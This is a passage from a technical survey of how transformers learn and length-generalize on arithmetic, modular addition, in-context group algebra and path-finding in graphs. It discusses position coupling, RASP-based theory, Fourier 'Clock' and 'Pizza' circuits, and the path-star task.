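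In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024), Cho and colleagues extended position coupling to sums of more than two numbers by adding a second label that identifies each operand. For 57 + 48 + 96, the model writes the running totals 0, 57, 105 and 201 with their digits reversed. Each operand digit shares one label with the digits in the same column and the other with the matching running total. In *predictive position coupling*, from *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025), the model predicts the label of each new token, so the method can be used when the right label depends on what the model has computed so far.

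### Which tasks have a short program

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues looked for a general rule for predicting when a transformer will generalize to longer inputs. They used RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. A RASP program has no loops or branches, but it can apply a function to each token separately, or select earlier tokens that meet a condition and combine their values, as attention does. Their restricted version, RASP-L, leaves out operations that seem hard to learn. For example, a RASP-L program can compare two positions or move to the next one, but it can't add positions or divide them by two.

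*What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization* conjectures that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them. The conjecture is only about the model's behaviour, so the trained weights need not resemble the program.

The evidence came from seven tasks. The researchers found short programs for counting, sorting, finding the most frequent token and copying a sequence without repeats, and models generalized well on all four. Models failed on the other three tasks, for which the researchers found no short program: plain addition, copying a sequence with repeats, and parity (whether the number of 1s is even).

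The standard program for addition has to find the middle of the prompt to know where the second number begins, and then calculate which digits to look up. RASP-L forbids both operations. Index hints replace them with a search. In 653 + 049, the program handles the tens as follows:

1. At the c in the second operand, it finds the earlier c and copies the 5 that follows it.
2. It adds this to the 4 in the second operand and keeps the result, 9.
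3. After it writes a c in the answer, it finds the c in the second operand and retrieves the 9.

The program then needs the carry. When the answer is reversed, it can recover the carry from the digits of the previous column in three lines of RASP-L. In the usual order, it has to find where each run of nines ends, and recovering the carry takes ten lines.

The experimental results fit this difference. With index hints, models generalized to longer random sums whether they wrote the answer's digits in the usual order or in reverse. But random sums rarely have long carries, so the researchers also tested 50-digit sums in which the carry runs through every column, as in 381 + 619 = 1000. Only the models that wrote the answer in reverse generalized to these sums. When the researchers made long and short carries equally common in training, models that used the usual order also generalized.

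That last result supports the condition about varied data, but it also shows how hard the conjecture is to refute. A model may fail on a task with a short program because of its training data, or succeed on a task without a known program because one exists that nobody has found. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine the shortest program for a given training set or predict what variety of data is enough. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) raises another doubt, that even a short program may be hard to learn because a large transformer with random initial weights mixes many computations.

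### What the C-RASP theory proves

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved part of the conjecture. They use C-RASP, a language whose programs count the earlier positions that meet a condition and compare the counts. For instance, such a program can check whether a string contains more a's than b's. It can use positions only locally, such as by looking one token back, or periodically, such as by distinguishing odd from even positions.

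Suppose a C-RASP program solves a task, and for each length *n* we choose a transformer that is correct on all inputs up to length *n*/2 and is close to the simplest one that is. The measure of simplicity includes the number of layers, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and how strongly position labels produce attention between distant tokens. The theorem guarantees that, from some *n* onwards, every transformer chosen is also correct on all inputs up to length *n*. Roughly, the limit on complexity leaves only a finite number of possible algorithms. Each wrong one fails at some length, so long enough training inputs rule them all out.

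The theorem assumes an idealised learner that gets every input up to half the length and finds a nearly simplest solution that fits them all perfectly. Real training uses only a sample of the inputs, and gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find such a solution. The theorem covers models with absolute position labels or none, but not those with rotary labels.

Even so, the theory predicted the results well. Huang and colleagues trained models on 17 simple formal languages with strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of 101 to 150 tokens. The models generalized to the longer strings for the 13 languages that have a C-RASP program and failed for the other four.

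Addition of *n*-digit numbers falls outside the theory's guarantee. If one person had the first operand and another had the rest of the input, a C-RASP program for addition would let them find the sum with the first person sending only a message whose length grows with the logarithm of *n*. But the sum depends on every digit of the first operand, and a message that short can't contain them all. A transformer that adds longer and longer numbers must therefore keep growing in depth, precision or some other part of the complexity measure.

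This result applies to plain sums with ordinary labels or none. Index hints change the input and need a new symbol for every additional column, whereas C-RASP assumes a fixed vocabulary. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension, C\*-RASP, that allows the vocabulary to grow. Position coupling avoids the restriction in another way, since two digits hundreds of tokens apart can have the same label and so count as neighbours.

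The theorem also doesn't establish how long the training inputs need to be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no computable formula can give a sufficient length for C-RASP programs in general. For a narrower class, which corresponds to transformers with fixed numerical precision, it gives an exponential bound. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) still describes C-RASP as the most predictive account its authors know.

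### The same training with different results

Even with a short program and a good set of labels, a particular run can fail. Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained ten models with FIRE and index hints on the same data in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. All ten were perfect on sums of up to 40 digits and had nearly the same training loss. On longer sums, some were close to perfect and others failed badly.

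The researchers combined three sets of initial weights with five orders of the training data. Accuracy on long sums often varied with the data order, even when the initial weights were the same, and it also fluctuated during a single run. Increasing the model from 25 million to 268 million parameters didn't make the results noticeably more consistent, and stronger regularization helped only slightly.

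*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found a similar split in reversed addition. Models that differed only in their random seed fell into two groups, one that succeeded on longer sums and one that failed. The split remained when the researchers replaced the share of exactly correct answers with a continuous measure, so counting an answer with one wrong digit as a failure doesn't fully explain it.

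The wrong answers in the ten FIRE runs suggest that many of the models learned most of the procedure. Excluding two runs with almost no correct answers, more than 90% of the wrong answers to 100-digit sums had only one wrong digit. A model with an independent 99% chance of getting each digit right would answer only about 37% of sums with 100 answer digits correctly. Small differences in how reliably models carry out the same steps can therefore cause large differences in exact accuracy.

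The variation is still a problem for the conjecture about short programs. The task, the format and the data were the same in all ten runs, so the length of the shortest program can't explain why some succeeded and others didn't. At most, that length affects how likely a run is to succeed.

### Finding the algorithm or receiving part of it

Cho and colleagues describe position coupling as a way to build the known structure of a task into a transformer. Before the model receives the sum, a program identifies the two operands, pads them and numbers their columns, using the position arithmetic that RASP-L forbids. The labels therefore supply the alignment, so a coupled model's ability to add 200-digit numbers isn't evidence that a transformer can discover how to align them.

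Index hints require the model to do more than position coupling does. The model has to connect each hint with the digit that follows it, use the hints to find matching digits, and continue the sequence of hints in the answer. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, one-layer models with hints couldn't even learn the training sums, while one-layer models with position coupling generalized to 200 digits.

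The labels don't supply the rule for adding a column or passing on a carry. Cho and colleagues studied how a one-layer model with two attention heads does this. In their example, to write the 7 in 702, one head should attend to the 6 and 0 in the hundreds column, and the other to the 5 and 4 in the tens column and the answer digit 0 below them. These are the digits needed for the column sum and the carry. The researchers had also built this attention pattern by hand to prove that a single layer can add very long numbers, and the trained model's attention closely followed it. Attention patterns alone don't prove that the model computes the carry this way, and the researchers didn't intervene on the heads to check.

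Multiplication by a two-digit number is a clearer case of a model learning something the labels don't provide. Each digit in the middle of the product depends on several operand digits, but at most two of them share its label. One-layer models failed even on training examples. Models with two or more layers learned the task and generalized to longer numbers, so they must have learned to combine digits with different labels.

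Of the three effects an encoding can have, position coupling mainly changes the task, because the network no longer has to find the columns. This makes column addition easier to learn. The self-improving models show that matching labels aren't strictly necessary, at least when the numbers in training grow one digit at a time. The designer of the labels must already know which tokens belong together. Cho and colleagues leave open how to choose labels for tasks where nobody knows this, such as ordinary text.

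## Modular arithmetic with fixed symbols and with reassigned symbols

In the tasks so far, every token keeps one meaning throughout training, so a model can store what it learns about a symbol in that symbol's embedding. But in school algebra, *x* can be 3 in one problem and 8 in the next. Researchers have trained transformers on both kinds of symbol using modular arithmetic. This arithmetic also arises when a sum spans several tokens.

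### Adding by rotation

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition mod 113. Each number from 0 to 112 was a single token, and the input was *a*, *b* and "=". The model trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It fitted these quickly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%.

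The researchers then worked out the algorithm from the weights. It places each number *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and the frequency *k* is a whole number. As with the angles in FoNE, adding the angles of *a* and *b* gives the angle of their sum modulo 113.

The network represents these angles by their sines and cosines and combines them in three steps:

1. The embeddings supply cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
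2. The attention and feed-forward layers form products of these, which give the position of the sum:
   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
3. For each possible answer *c*, the output weights compute a score:
   cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

The score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all others. Step 3 needs only a weighted sum, because cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are constants that the output weights can store. Step 2 is harder, since it multiplies one input by another.

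Take 3 + 4 = 2 in addition mod 5. With *k* = 1, neighbouring numbers are 72° apart, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. The cosine of the sum is (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95) = −0.81, and the sine is (−0.59 × 0.31) + (−0.81 × −0.95) = 0.59. These are the coordinates of the point at 144°, which is where 2 sits. With *k* = 2, neighbouring numbers are 144° apart. The scores are:

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
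|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for *k* = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score for *k* = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A single frequency is enough to identify the right answer, but the margin shrinks as the modulus grows. For modulus 113, the closest wrong answer scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The closest wrong answers differ from one frequency to another, so adding the scores from several frequencies separates the right answer from the rest. The model of Nanda and colleagues used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

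The evidence for this algorithm is unusually complete. The embeddings had substantial components at only six frequencies, including these five. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explained 95% of the variance in the model's output scores. Of the 512 neurons in the feed-forward layer, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency, and replacing those 433 with their formulas did not change accuracy.

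The researchers also found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the model's output scores raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except those five lowered the loss by 70%. When they deleted the ten directions in the feed-forward activations that carry the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among 113 answers.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how a network arrives at such a solution. In the small feed-forward networks it studies, several frequencies compete within each neuron, and the random initial weights determine which one dominates. A single neuron gives a noisy signal, but neurons with the same frequency end up with evenly spread phases, so their errors largely cancel. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that such accounts assume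 the Fourier description, and tries to derive it from the statistics of the training data.

### Renaming the numbers once

Because the tokens start as arbitrary labels, renaming the numbers once, before training, doesn't change the problem the network has to learn. For example, multiplying nonzero numbers mod 113 is the same as adding mod 112 with the numbers renamed. The renaming is easier to see mod 5, where the powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 3. If we replace these numbers with their exponents, 0, 1, 2 and 3, then 3 × 4 = 2 becomes 3 + 2 = 1, which is correct addition mod 4. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses this equivalence to extend its experiments from addition to multiplication.

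The names matter more to the person interpreting the network. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) uses these exponents to analyse a transformer trained on modular multiplication. An earlier study reported that models trained on such tasks use all frequencies, with no clear pattern. A wave that is regular in the exponents looks irregular when the numbers are in their usual order.

The central step can stay the same even when pictures replace the tokens. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), a network receives images of the two operands and generates an image of the answer. Its feed-forward layer contains the same products of sines and cosines.

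### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that networks with the same encoding and training data can differ in how they combine the two angles. They call the procedure above the Clock. Their alternative, the Pizza, averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint is

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

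so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. On a clock face, the midpoints for 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 lie between the centre and 3. The pair 7 + 11 also adds up to 6, and its midpoint is on the same line but on the opposite side, towards 9. The network therefore has to treat both ends of a line alike. It can do so with absolute values, which are easy to build from standard neurons, whereas the Clock has to multiply its inputs.

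The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock doesn't share. Its score for an answer *c* is

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

and the first factor vanishes when the two numbers are opposite each other. On a clock face, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different sums, but both midpoints are at the centre. Networks compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

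Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers on addition mod 59, one with ordinary attention and one that weighted all tokens equally. When they kept only one circle in the equal-weight model's embeddings, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. With three circles, this model got 91.4% of sums right, while the model with ordinary attention got all of them right. The researchers then varied how much of the ordinary attention the model kept. Its behaviour changed from near-Clock to near-Pizza at a fairly sharp boundary, and wider models needed more ordinary attention to stay near-Clock.

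These comparisons cover only models whose embeddings form nearly perfect circles. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers in the main experiments and at most 12% of those with two to four layers met that criterion. Other models arranged their embeddings along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those models add.

### Two algorithms or two versions of one

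In 2025, two papers by overlapping groups of researchers argued that the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits addition mod 10 into additions mod 2 and mod 5. The separate remainders together determine the answer. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a class of candidates, and the two classes have only one number in common.

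A prime such as 113 has no factors besides 1 and itself, so there are no exact classes of this kind, but a network can use approximate ones. At frequency 14, adding 8 to a number moves it 112/113 of the way around the circle, almost back to where it started. This makes 50, 58 and 66 neighbours on that circle, and a neuron can respond to a stretch of neighbours. Another frequency groups the numbers differently, and a few frequencies together identify the answer. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The counts they measured in Clock, Pizza and feed-forward networks closely fit a logarithmic curve.

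Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally. They examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons in hundreds of networks and found the disc of midpoints in both types of transformer, and even in a Clock model that Zhong and colleagues had published. If they are right, the products in step 2 come mainly from the neurons' response to a sum of the two embeddings, and attention multiplies much less than Zhong and colleagues thought.

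This is good evidence that the two types of network share their first stage. They still differ, since one model's scores depended much more on *a* − *b* than the other's. McCracken and colleagues also define their common algorithm as a template that allows different implementations. Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as one algorithm or two therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is.

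The format of the input had a clearer effect. Feed-forward networks with one hidden layer learned nearly every available frequency when each number was given as a one-hot vector. Adding a trainable embedding table or another layer reduced this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. How the network combines the two embeddings also matters. Adding them produces a disc, while concatenating them produces a torus, which keeps the two angles separate.

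All the circular solutions store each number's angle in its embedding, which works only if a symbol always stands for the same number.

### Letters that change meaning in every sequence

In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) removed that possibility. Their models learned products in finite groups. A group is a set with an associative operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set. It has an identity element, which leaves any element it is combined with unchanged, and every element has an inverse. The integers mod *n* form a cyclic group under addition, with identity 0. The rotations and reflections of a regular polygon form a dihedral group, where the order in which two elements are combined can matter.

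The vocabulary consisted of 16 letters, an equals sign and a comma. Each training sequence contained 200 facts such as "bt=k", or about 1,000 tokens. For each sequence, a program drew one or more groups from eight cyclic groups with three to ten elements and three dihedral groups with six, eight or ten. It then randomly gave each element its own letter. There are about 29 billion ways to assign letters to a ten-element group, so the model can learn what a letter stands for only from the facts in the sequence. The main model had four layers with eight attention heads each.

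Longer sequences made the task easier. With 200 facts, about 90% of queries repeat an earlier fact or reverse the order of its two letters, compared with 45% for 50 facts. In tests that removed both kinds of match, the model still reached near-perfect accuracy with enough facts, although this ability appeared only after a long plateau in training.

Todd and colleagues considered five strategies and built a test set for each. In the examples below, the letters m, b, t and k stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3 in addition mod 4.

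| Strategy | Useful earlier facts | Query and answer | Accuracy, 50 facts | Accuracy, 200 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | bt=k | bt=k | 100% | 100% |
| Commutative copying | tb=k | bt=k | 98% | 99% |
| Identity recognition | mb=b | mk=k | 99% | 98% |
| Closure-based cancellation | bm=b, bb=t, bk=m | bt=k | 97% | 76% |
| Associativity | tb=k, tt=m, mb=b | tk=b | 60% | 40% |

Cancellation finds a product by elimination. The facts in the example show that b belongs to the same group as m, t and k. Combining b with different elements must give different results, and b, t and m are already the results of other products with b, so bt must be k. Associativity finds a product by combining several facts. Since k = tb, the product tk equals t(tb) = (tt)b = mb = b.

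The low scores for associativity suggest that the model only partly learned it. In a separate comparison of model sizes, associativity scores ranged from 52% to 88% among models with at least 93% overall accuracy, and a model with the main model's architecture scored 86%. Scores for both associativity and cancellation fell in long sequences, even though these contain more facts. This may be because the long test sequences repeat a few facts many times, which makes them unlike the training data.

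### What the interventions show

Todd and colleagues also intervened on the model's activations for every strategy except associativity. One attention head in the last layer, head 3.6, does most of the copying. They took its output from a sequence that contained the answer to the query and inserted it into a sequence that didn't. This raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average, while intervening on any other head raised it by no more than 0.08. For commutative copying, head 3.6 had an effect of 0.48.

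The head copies even when copying gives the wrong answer. In a dihedral group, bt and tb can be different elements. On such groups, when only the reversed fact was available, the letter the head favoured most matched the letter it attended to in 97% of cases but was correct in only 32.5%. For the model to answer these queries correctly, its other parts have to outweigh the head.

Identity recognition combines two effects. One head raises the scores of both letters in the query, and head 3.6 lowers the score of the letter that earlier facts identify as the identity. A direction in the activations controls the first effect. Pushing activations along it on ordinary queries made the model answer with one of the two query letters 99.2% of the time. Adding a false fact could also influence which one it gave. The model gave the right letter in 96.1% of cases when the false fact made the left letter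 act as the identity, and the left letter in 79.6% when the false fact was about the right letter.

For cancellation, Todd and colleagues trained a procedure to find two small subspaces of the activations, one for the letters in the group and one for the letters already eliminated. Suppose one sequence allows b, m, t and k and another rules out b, t and m. Transferring the first set into the second sequence should produce the answer k. Transferring the group's letters in this way gave the predicted answer in more than 99% of cases. Transferring the eliminated letters worked about as well when the researchers excluded queries involving the identity. With those queries included, success levelled off around 75%, which suggests the model handles them by a separate mechanism.

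These mechanisms don't explain everything the model can do. Todd and colleagues wrote a program for each strategy and counted how many queries it could solve when no copying was possible, averaged over different sequence lengths. Identity recognition solved 28.7% and cancellation another 39.1%. The model got 87.3% right, which leaves nearly 20 percentage points unexplained. Associativity could solve 16.9%, but the model is unreliable at it. Some correct answers may be lucky guesses, because the cancellation program counts a query as solved only if exactly one letter remains, and a model that had narrowed the options to two would still guess right half the time.

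The strategies carry over to new groups. Once it had enough facts, the model was nearly perfect on three groups of eight elements that it had never seen in training. It did worse on quasigroups, which obey the cancellation law but need not be associative, reaching at most about 50% accuracy when copying was impossible. But on the queries that cancellation alone can solve, it reached 100% with about 50 facts, as one would expect if it applies cancellation as a general rule.

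The model's strong performance on semigroups is harder to explain, because none of the three mechanisms beyond plain copying is guaranteed to work on them. Semigroups are associative but need not obey the cancellation law or have an identity.

### What the comparison leaves open

Todd and colleagues contrast their results with the Fourier algorithm and conclude that the strategies a transformer learns depend on the structure of the task. Both the task structure and the encoding differ between the two settings. With fixed symbols, 41 + 90 mod 113 is always 18, so a model can store everything it needs in its weights. With reassigned letters, the answer to "bt=" depends on earlier facts in the sequence.

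*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) describes this difference in terms of which renamings of the tokens preserve a task. In addition mod 113, the only renamings that keep every correct sum correct are the 112 that multiply every number by the same nonzero number. In the algebra task, practically any swap of letters turns a valid sequence into an equally likely one, except swaps involving one letter that never stood for the identity in training. A letter's embedding therefore has almost nothing to record about the letter's place in a group.

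This rules out the usual Fourier algorithm by design, so its absence from the embeddings isn't an experimental finding. The model could still work out which letter stands for which element and then, in its later layers, assign angles to the letters. The interventions show that it uses other mechanisms, but they don't rule out this one, particularly for the queries that remain unexplained.

The two experiments differ in other ways. The mod 113 model had one layer and learned one large commutative group, while the algebra model had four layers and learned eleven small groups, some non-commutative. Copying could solve most queries in the algebra training data but none of the new sums mod 113.

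Experiments on ordering have a cleaner design. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, taught transformers and 40 people a single ordering of seven items. They then asked about pairs of these items and about pairs of new items whose order followed from statements in the context, such as "Leo is taller than Max". Accuracy on the familiar items rose with their distance in the ordering, as expected if the learner compares stored positions. It fell with distance for new items, because a longer chain of statements gives more chances for error.

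In that comparison, familiar items came with an uninformative context, so familiarity and the source of the information still varied together. Russin and colleagues also trained a network on data in which one ordering was very frequent, then reversed that ordering in the context, so that the information in the weights and the context conflicted. The network's immediate answers mostly followed the ordering in its weights, but its answers shifted towards the context when it could write out reasoning steps.

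For algebra, a cleaner comparison would use the same architecture, groups, 200-fact sequences and held-out queries, and vary only how often the letters change meaning. All sequences could share one assignment, draw from a pool of ten or a thousand, or each have their own. The comparison would need many random seeds, because Musat and colleagues found that the initial weights alone can determine which of several circuits a small transformer learns.

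It would also have to replace the information that reassignment removes. Each sequence could start with a key that gives the letters' values, such as b = 1 and t = 2 in addition mod 10. The context would then provide the information that embeddings provide for fixed symbols. If the model then represented the letters as angles in its middle layers, the missing information would probably be why Todd and colleagues found other mechanisms. The changing symbols themselves, or the ease of copying, would be a better explanation if the model still relied on copying and cancelling.

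## Graphs written as lists of edges

Node names in a graph prompt work like the reassigned letters in Todd and colleagues' algebra experiments. A node called 7 can be anywhere in the next graph, so the model has to infer its position from the edges in the prompt. A graph's edges have no natural order, but a sequence has to list them in some order, and that order can determine whether a small transformer learns to find a path.

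### A path with one decision

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, introduced a path-finding problem now known as the path-star task. Several arms of equal length lead outwards from a start node. The model receives the edges, the start node and the node at the end of one arm (the goal), and has to write out that arm. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example that starts at node 4 and has the arms 4–9–1–3, 4–8–2–7 and 4–5–10–6. The goal is node 7. The edges can be listed in many orders, such as these two:

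| Order of edges | Graph | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 2 7, 4 5, 10 6, 4 8, 1 3, 8 2, 4 9, 5 10, 9 1 | 4 7 | 4 8 2 7 |
| Arms intact | 4 5, 5 10, 10 6, 4 8, 8 2, 2 7, 4 9, 9 1, 1 3 | 4 7 | 4 8 2 7 |

Each node name is one token, and a separator token, shown here as a comma, ends each edge. The names are drawn at random for every graph.

Only the first step, from 4 to 8, requires a choice. After that, a single edge leads onwards from each node. A person would find the first step by working backwards from 7, through the edges 2 7 and 8 2.

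Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer from scratch, fine-tuned the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and trained Mamba, an architecture that replaces attention with a running state. They shuffled the edges and used up to 200,000 training graphs. The models fitted these perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they found the right path only about 1/*D* of the time, the same accuracy as picking one of the *D* arms at random.

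The models had learned the rest of the path. When the researchers supplied a random neighbour of the start as the first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. (The exceptions were graphs with many arms, which were hard to train on.)

### Why training gives so little help with the first step

During next-token training, a model predicting the 2 in the path 4 8 2 7 is given the correct 8, so it only has to find the edge that begins with 8. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

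A model can learn this rule quickly, and the loss on the later nodes then falls close to zero. After that, those nodes provide no training signal about how the path relates to the goal, and only the loss on the first step remains. Finding the 8 from the 7 takes two lookups in a row, and longer arms take more, but getting only some of the lookups right does not reduce the loss. A network that could carry out any of *C* operations at each of *l* steps would have to find the one correct combination among *C*<sup>*l*</sup>.

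Two changes to the training support this explanation. In the first, the models wrote the path backwards, as 7 2 8 4. Each step is then a single lookup, and even models trained from scratch learned the task. In the second, the researchers replaced the path in the model's input with dummy tokens, so the model had to predict every node from the graph and the question alone. Most models couldn't even fit the training data, but on some of the easier graphs they succeeded on new examples too. In one such run, accuracy rose first for the nodes nearest the goal, as one would expect if the model worked backwards.

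Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Belief State Transformer* that once a model has mastered the cheat, the remaining task is at least as hard as parity (whether a string has an even number of 1s). They turn any string of bits into a graph with two arms. The nodes can be drawn in two rows, upper and lower, with the start to their left. Each bit determines how one column connects to the next. The edges go straight across for a 0 and cross between the rows for a 1. For the string 101, the arm that begins in the upper row crosses to the lower row, stays there and then crosses back. The arm that ends in the upper row therefore begins there exactly when the number of 1s is even, so choosing the right first step gives the parity.

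Gradient-based training struggles with parity on long strings, and researchers have conjectured that the data and computation needed grow exponentially with length, so failure on long arms is unsurprising. But many of the experiments used arms of only five nodes, including the start. Such an arm encodes three bits, or eight possible strings, and the parity of three bits isn't hard. The reduction therefore can't fully explain why models fail on graphs this small.

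Hu and colleagues also changed the training. Their model has a second encoder that reads the end of a sequence backwards, and it learns to predict both the token after the beginning and the token before the ending. The model learned all three kinds of graph they tried, including one with two arms of 20 nodes, and did not need the ending at test time. An ordinary transformer trained on the same data picked arms at random, as did their model when they removed the task of predicting the previous token.

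### What shuffling does to the graph

Frydenlund kept next-token training and varied how the graph was written. The models were decoder-only transformers with six layers, trained on two million examples with arms of five nodes. For each setting, Frydenlund trained 11 models with different random seeds and counted a run as successful if the model got at least 95% of new paths right:

| Order of edges | Position of question | Path written from | 2 arms | 3 arms | 4 arms | 5 arms |
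|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | After the graph | Start | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shuffled | Before the graph | Start | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Arms intact | After the graph | Start | 100% | 36% | 9% | 9% |
| Arms intact | Before the graph | Start | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shuffled | After the graph | Goal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the arms intact and the question first, every run succeeded, although the cheat was still available for the later nodes. In another test, models had to output only the first step, so they couldn't use the cheat, but with shuffled edges they still failed in every run. The difficulty is therefore learning the first step from the goal alone, not the presence of later nodes in the answer. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's account, the model faces the same difficulty once the cheat has used up the other supervision.

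Intact arms make that much easier. In the example, the 8 comes exactly six tokens before the 7, so a model can find the goal in the list and look six tokens back without following any edges. Frydenlund wrote this procedure in RASP, a programming language that mirrors a transformer's operations, and it takes a fixed number of steps however long the arms are. But the distance depends on the arm length, which was the same throughout training, so a model using this rule would fail on longer arms, much as an addition model fails when it has learned a fixed distance between matching digits. The 100% success rate is therefore weak evidence that these models can find paths.

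With shuffled edges, a model has to reconstruct the arms. Frydenlund's simplest programs for this follow the arms one edge at a time, so the number of layers they need grows with the length of the arms. A faster program doubles the distance it covers at each step but needs spare tokens to store intermediate results. In a decoder-only model, each token can only use information from earlier ones. If the edge 2 7 comes after 8 2, the model can connect them at 2 7. If it comes before, the model has to connect them at 8 2, so the two orders require different rules. Frydenlund proves that a decoder-only transformer can solve the task, but no run with shuffled edges learned to do so in the forward direction.

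Overfitting also makes the task harder. There are so many possible graphs that a model almost never sees the same one with two different goals, so it can fit the training data through chance correlations between the goal and other nodes. Frydenlund therefore added a second copy of each graph, with a different goal, to the same batch. With four intact arms and the question last, this raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 10 out of 11. With shuffled edges, it reduced overfitting on graphs with three or more arms, but the success rate stayed at zero.

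Some other architectures did learn from shuffled edges. An encoder-decoder model, whose encoder can use information from the whole graph at every position, succeeded in 5 of 11 runs on graphs with three arms, with two extra copies of each graph in the batch. It was trained to predict next tokens, so next-token training doesn't make the task impossible. An encoder-only model with more layers succeeded in at least 10 of 11 runs for every number of arms. Neither its architecture nor its training explains this result alone. The training hid random parts of the path, which often made the cheat unusable, but a model trained in the same way with a separate encoder for the graph mostly failed. Frydenlund doesn't explain this difference.

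*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) found that models could recognise both ends of a graph's arms but couldn't tell which ends belonged together. Before answering, the models listed the first node and end node of each arm in a scratchpad. When the list was sorted by first node, they predicted the first nodes but had to guess the end nodes. With four arms, their accuracies on the first three end nodes were 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2, and they got the last one right by elimination. When the list was sorted by end node, they predicted the end nodes but failed on the first nodes.

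### How the two accounts fit together

Bachmann and Nagarajan's account explains why the models learn every step but the first, and why writing the path backwards helps. It doesn't explain why keeping the arms intact also helps, since that leaves the answer and the training objective unchanged. Frydenlund's account explains both this and why the position of the question matters. But the order of the edges can't be the whole explanation, because Hu and colleagues' model learned from shuffled edges once its training objective changed.

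The two accounts are compatible if the difficulty depends on both how much work the input leaves for the first step and how much supervision is left to learn it. When the arms are intact, the first step needs only one lookup at a fixed distance, and a model can learn that from the first step alone. When the edges are shuffled, the model has to learn several lookups in a row, and the goal by itself gives too little guidance. Frydenlund therefore expects the same failure on other problems where a model must reconstruct a graph from shuffled edges, but doubts that it extends to next-token prediction in general.

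Writing the path backwards changes the task at each step. Keeping the arms intact also changes it, though less obviously, because it adds information about which edges belong together. The path-star results therefore don't show that two encodings of the same information led to different path-finding algorithms.

### The same kind of graph in the weights

A model can also learn a graph's edges during training instead of reading them in the prompt. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer and a Mamba model on one fixed path-star graph at a time. The largest graph had 10,000 arms and about 50,000 nodes. Some training examples contained a single edge, written in either direction. Others gave the end of an arm and asked for the path to it from the start. The path examples covered 75% of the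 arms, and the researchers tested the models on the rest.

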